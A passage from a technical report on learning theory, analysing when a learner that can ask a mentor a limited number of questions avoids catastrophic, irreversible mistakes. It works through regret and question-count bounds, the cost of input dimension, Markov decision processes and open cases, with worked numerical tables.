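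The next table, calculated for this report, covers the cases in between for a trillion rounds, 10,000 questions and L = 1. The wrong action has an average risk of L/(4f) over a section, and a guess is wrong half the time, so each round in a section where the learner hasn't asked a question adds L/(8f) on average.

| Sections | Risks added up | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0 | 100% |
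| 10⁶ | about 124,000 | practically 0 |
| 10⁸ | 1,250 | practically 0 |
| 10¹⁰ | 12.5 | 4 in a million |
| 10¹² | 0.125 | 88% |

The danger is greatest when the number of sections is between the number of questions and the number of rounds, as in the theorem on intervals. The proof uses f = √(qT) sections, where q is the limit on questions and T is the number of rounds. In the example, this gives 10⁸ sections.

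### The proof in outline

The learner can ask in at most q sections, so there are at least f − q sections where it never asks. In each of these, it has no information about the coin flip, so the action it takes more often on inputs in the section's middle half is wrong with probability 1/2. The probability that this action is wrong in fewer than a quarter of the unasked sections is at most e^(−(f−q)/16).

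The middle half of a section receives T/(2f) inputs on average. Any set of sections chosen in advance receives at least half of its average number, except with a probability of at most e^(−T/(16f)). In the middle half, a mistake adds at least L/(4f) to the risk, and in the sections just counted the learner is wrong on at least half of these inputs. Multiplying everything together gives a total of at least

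L/(4f) × 1/2 × T/(4f) × (f − q)/4 = LT(f − q)/(128f²).

The learner's chance of survival is at most e raised to minus this number. With a trillion rounds, 10,000 questions, 10⁸ sections and L = 1, the number is 78.1, so the chance is at most about 1 in 10³⁴. No single mistake in this example adds more than five billionths to the risk, but the learner makes about 500 billion mistakes. The true total is 1,250, as shown in the table. This is 16 times the proof's figure of 78.1 because the proof rounds down at every step.

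With f = √(qT), the total grows like √(T/q), so it becomes infinite as T grows and the chance of survival goes to zero.

The printed proof has a small gap. It applies a bound for sections chosen in advance to the sections where the learner is wrong. Those sections depend on the inputs, because the learner can see where inputs fall before deciding where to ask. The theorem still holds because the share of sections that receive too few inputs goes to zero. In the example, the chance that even one of the 10⁸ sections receives fewer than half its average number of inputs is negligible.

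Asking questions in a small fixed share p of rounds doesn't solve the problem either. By the same calculation as in the table, the most dangerous number of sections is about twice the number of questions, and the risks then add up to about L/(32p). For L = 1, a learner that asks in 1% of rounds has about a 4% chance of surviving, however long the run.

No real mentor decides by flipping a coin in each of 100 million sections, but a learner can exploit this only if it knows something about which rules the mentor might follow. Similarity doesn't provide this knowledge, because it links an input only to nearby inputs.

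Limiting the class lets the mentor's answers in some sections narrow down what is possible in the rest. Interval rules, which have VC dimension 2, can label 10⁸ sections in only about 5 × 10¹⁵ ways, compared with 2 to the power of 100 million for unrestricted rules. The rules in the proof can label one input from each section in every possible way, so their VC dimension is f, the number of sections. The proof needs f to grow with T, because with any fixed number of sections, a long enough run gives the learner time to ask in all of them.

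### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

If similarity limits the harm of each mistake and the class limits the number of mistakes, a learner can use both. In their 2026 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues start from any learner that works well in standard online learning, which they call the default algorithm, and add a rule for asking. Each round goes as follows:

1. The default algorithm proposes an action for the current input.
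2. The learner looks through its stored answers for the nearest input on which the mentor took that same action.
3. If there is none within a distance ε, the current input is unfamiliar. The learner asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The learner also asks in randomly chosen rounds, k of them on average, and trains the default algorithm on these answers only.

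In step 2, the learner searches only for mentor answers that match the proposed action. Suppose the mentor took action 0 at input 0.300 and the default algorithm proposes action 1 at input 0.301. The mentor's answer at 0.300 is no evidence that action 1 is safe at 0.301, so the learner must either find a nearby input where the mentor took action 1 or ask the mentor.

A learner that trains on random rounds can limit its mistakes even though it sees few labels. If the default algorithm makes at most R mistakes on k labeled rounds, its expected number of mistakes over all T rounds is at most R × T/k, because the labeled rounds are a fair sample of all rounds. For singletons, R is 1, so a learner that trains on 1% of rounds makes at most 100 mistakes in expectation. An adversary can reach this bound by repeating the one exceptional input until the learner asks for its label.

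Each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, since the mentor took the same action on an input within ε.

The learner could still ask too many questions, because every unfamiliar input leads to one. Some of these questions come in rounds where the proposal was wrong, and the limit on mistakes also limits their number. In the other rounds the proposal was right. Any two inputs from those rounds with the same action must be more than ε apart, or the learner would have recognized the later one as familiar. On a line of length 1, there is room for about 1/ε of these inputs per action. In n dimensions the number is of order 1/εⁿ.

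### The guarantees

Theorem 6 of the 2026 paper gives bounds for two cases. Either the class has finite VC dimension d and the inputs are smoothed, or the class has finite Littlestone dimension d and the inputs are adversarial. With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), up to constant factors,

- additive regret is at most L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ), and
- the expected number of questions is at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ), where D is the greatest distance between any two inputs.

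The 1/σ terms disappear in the adversarial case. Regret is subconstant and the number of questions is sublinear in both cases. The bound for the logarithmic version of regret must be divided by the lowest possible payoff, because the same loss lowers the logarithm more when the payoff is small.

The theorem leaves out the constants, but the steps above give exact numbers for particular classes. The calculations here are new to this report. For interval rules with uniform inputs on the line, a trillion rounds and L = 1, the theorem sets k = 1 billion and ε = one millionth. With the weighting method described earlier for smoothed inputs as the default algorithm, the learner makes at most about 99,000 expected mistakes, which together add at most 0.1 to the risk. It asks in about 0.1% of rounds. Without local generalization, catastrophe was almost certain for the same class and inputs.

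For a class of Littlestone dimension 10 with adversarial inputs, the same settings allow at most 10,000 expected mistakes, which add at most 0.01 to the risk.

With a smaller ε, so that the interval learner treats an input as familiar only within one billionth, the added risk falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, while the share of rounds with a question rises to at most 0.3%. In general, the theorem's ε is larger than it needs to be. Setting ε = k^(−1/n) improves the regret rate from T^(−1/(2n+2)) to T^(−1/(2n)) and keeps the number of questions at the same order. On the line, this gives T^(3/4) questions and regret of order T^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the bucket algorithm on thresholds.

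The 2025 version of the result used a specific default algorithm. On the line, its regret fell like T^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, and its number of questions grew like T^(5/6). In Theorem 6, regret falls like T^(−1/4) and the number of questions grows like T^(3/4), so the newer settings require fewer questions but allow more regret.

The learner has to know the class and the number of rounds, T, but not L or σ. Plaut and colleagues write that the learner can avoid needing to know T by a standard trick, restarting with longer and longer horizons. This works for sublinear regret but not for subconstant regret. With a perfectly safe mentor, the total shortfall never decreases during a run, so a learner that behaves the same way for every T cannot make the total approach zero as T grows unless it stays at zero throughout. Such a learner can only keep the total below some small fixed level,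 for example by asking the mentor in every round at first.

### The cost of dimension

An input with n features is a point in n dimensions, and the number of questions needed to become familiar with a region grows exponentially with n. The next table shows the bounds of Theorem 6 with d = L = 1, no 1/σ term and all constants ignored, so its values are only rough orders of magnitude.

| Dimensions | Share of rounds with a question, T = 1 million | Rounds until the regret bound is below 1 | Rounds until it is below 0.01 |
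|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5,500 | 10¹⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 24 million | 2 × 10²² |
| 3 | 18% | 2 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 32% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 1.4 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁹⁵ |

Regret measured as a probability can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is useless. In ten dimensions, the bound first rises to about 8, at 3.6 billion rounds, and drops below 1 only after about 10⁴⁴ rounds. A system that had made a billion decisions per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶. With the smaller ε, the bound still takes about 10³⁹ rounds to drop below 1.

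These are upper bounds, so they don't show that a learner in ten dimensions would fail. For a class of finite Littlestone dimension, the bounds don't need the logarithm, because the default algorithm makes at most d mistakes on its labeled rounds, however many there are. Without the logarithm, the bound for d = L = 1 is below 1 from the second round on, but it still takes 10⁴⁴ rounds to fall to 0.01.

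Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest giving the learner an initial set of recorded decisions, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. This would help most if the recordings covered the regions where later inputs fall.

Images and sensor readings often have thousands of features, but the relevant dimension is that of the space where similar inputs carry similar risk. The algorithm only needs the distance to the nearest input with a stored answer, and a designer can measure that distance on a few well-chosen features. But if those features omit something that matters for safety, local generalization can fail, as in the X-ray example.

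### When actions affect later inputs

So far, regret has compared the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, but a wrong action can also lead to situations the mentor would never have faced. In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Plaut and colleagues allow steps that cannot be undone, give the learner a single run without resets, and compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. Their 2025 paper left open whether a learner could achieve sublinear regret with a sublinear number of queries in this setting. The 2026 paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, proves that the same algorithm does.

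The proof treats leaving the mentor's likely path as the catastrophe. If the learner's total chance of leaving is small, it loses at most that chance times the reward of the remaining rounds. Regret in the Markov decision process (MDP) is therefore at most T + 1 times the subconstant additive regret, and so is sublinear in T. The proof still assumes that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. If the class has only finite VC dimension, transitions must also be random enough to produce smoothed states.

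### Finite VC dimension with adversarial inputs

Theorem 6 does not cover classes with finite VC dimension but infinite Littlestone dimension when the inputs are adversarial. Plaut and colleagues listed this case as unresolved in 2025. The 2026 paper covers the same two combinations of class and inputs, so it leaves the case open, and no later paper appears to have settled it as of October 2026. The bucket algorithm covers only rules that divide the line into few segments, and a class with low VC dimension can include rules with many segments.

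Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, come close to this case from another direction. Their learner sees every label and has no mentor. They compare it with a rule that is charged a mistake whenever moving the input by at most γ could make its answer wrong. For any sequence of inputs, the learner makes at most

√(T · d · ln(eC/d))

more expected mistakes than the best rule measured in this way, where d is the VC dimension and C is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the inputs. For thresholds with γ = 0.001, this is about 2,700 extra mistakes in a million rounds. Montasser and colleagues show that for some classes no learner can improve on the bound.

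On the random bisecting sequence, almost every input soon lies within γ of the threshold, and even the best rule is charged with about 500,000 mistakes. The guarantee then allows the learner about as many mistakes and does not limit where they occur. Under local generalization, mistakes within γ of a boundary add at most Lγ to the risk, but an adversary could mix in inputs far from the threshold, where a few mistakes may be enough for a catastrophe. Settling the open case this way would require limiting the harm from distant mistakes separately and using only a sublinear number of labels.

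Another approach restricts the adversary less than smoothing does. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) gives general conditions on the adversary's available input distributions under which a class is learnable. These conditions recover the known results for finite Littlestone dimension, a single fixed distribution and smoothed inputs, and the paper also works them out for classes of VC dimension 1 and for linear classifiers. The conditions are for standard online learning, so they don't by themselves give subconstant regret with a mentor.

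### Assumptions and outcomes

The table shows when a learner that asks a sublinear number of questions can achieve subconstant regret. Without local generalization, every mistake may be fatal. The positive results with local generalization assume a fixed L and a bounded range of inputs.

| Local generalization | Class | Inputs | Subconstant regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Thresholds on the continuous line | Adversarial | Impossible |
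| No | Singletons and the always-0 rule | Adversarial | Impossible |
| No | Intervals | Uniform random | Impossible |
| No | Thresholds | Smoothed | Possible |
| Yes | All rules | Uniform random | Impossible |
| Yes | Finite VC dimension | Smoothed | Possible |
| Yes | Finite Littlestone dimension | Adversarial | Possible |
| Yes | Rules on the line with a bounded number of segments | Adversarial | Possible |
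| Yes | Finite VC dimension in general | Adversarial | Open |
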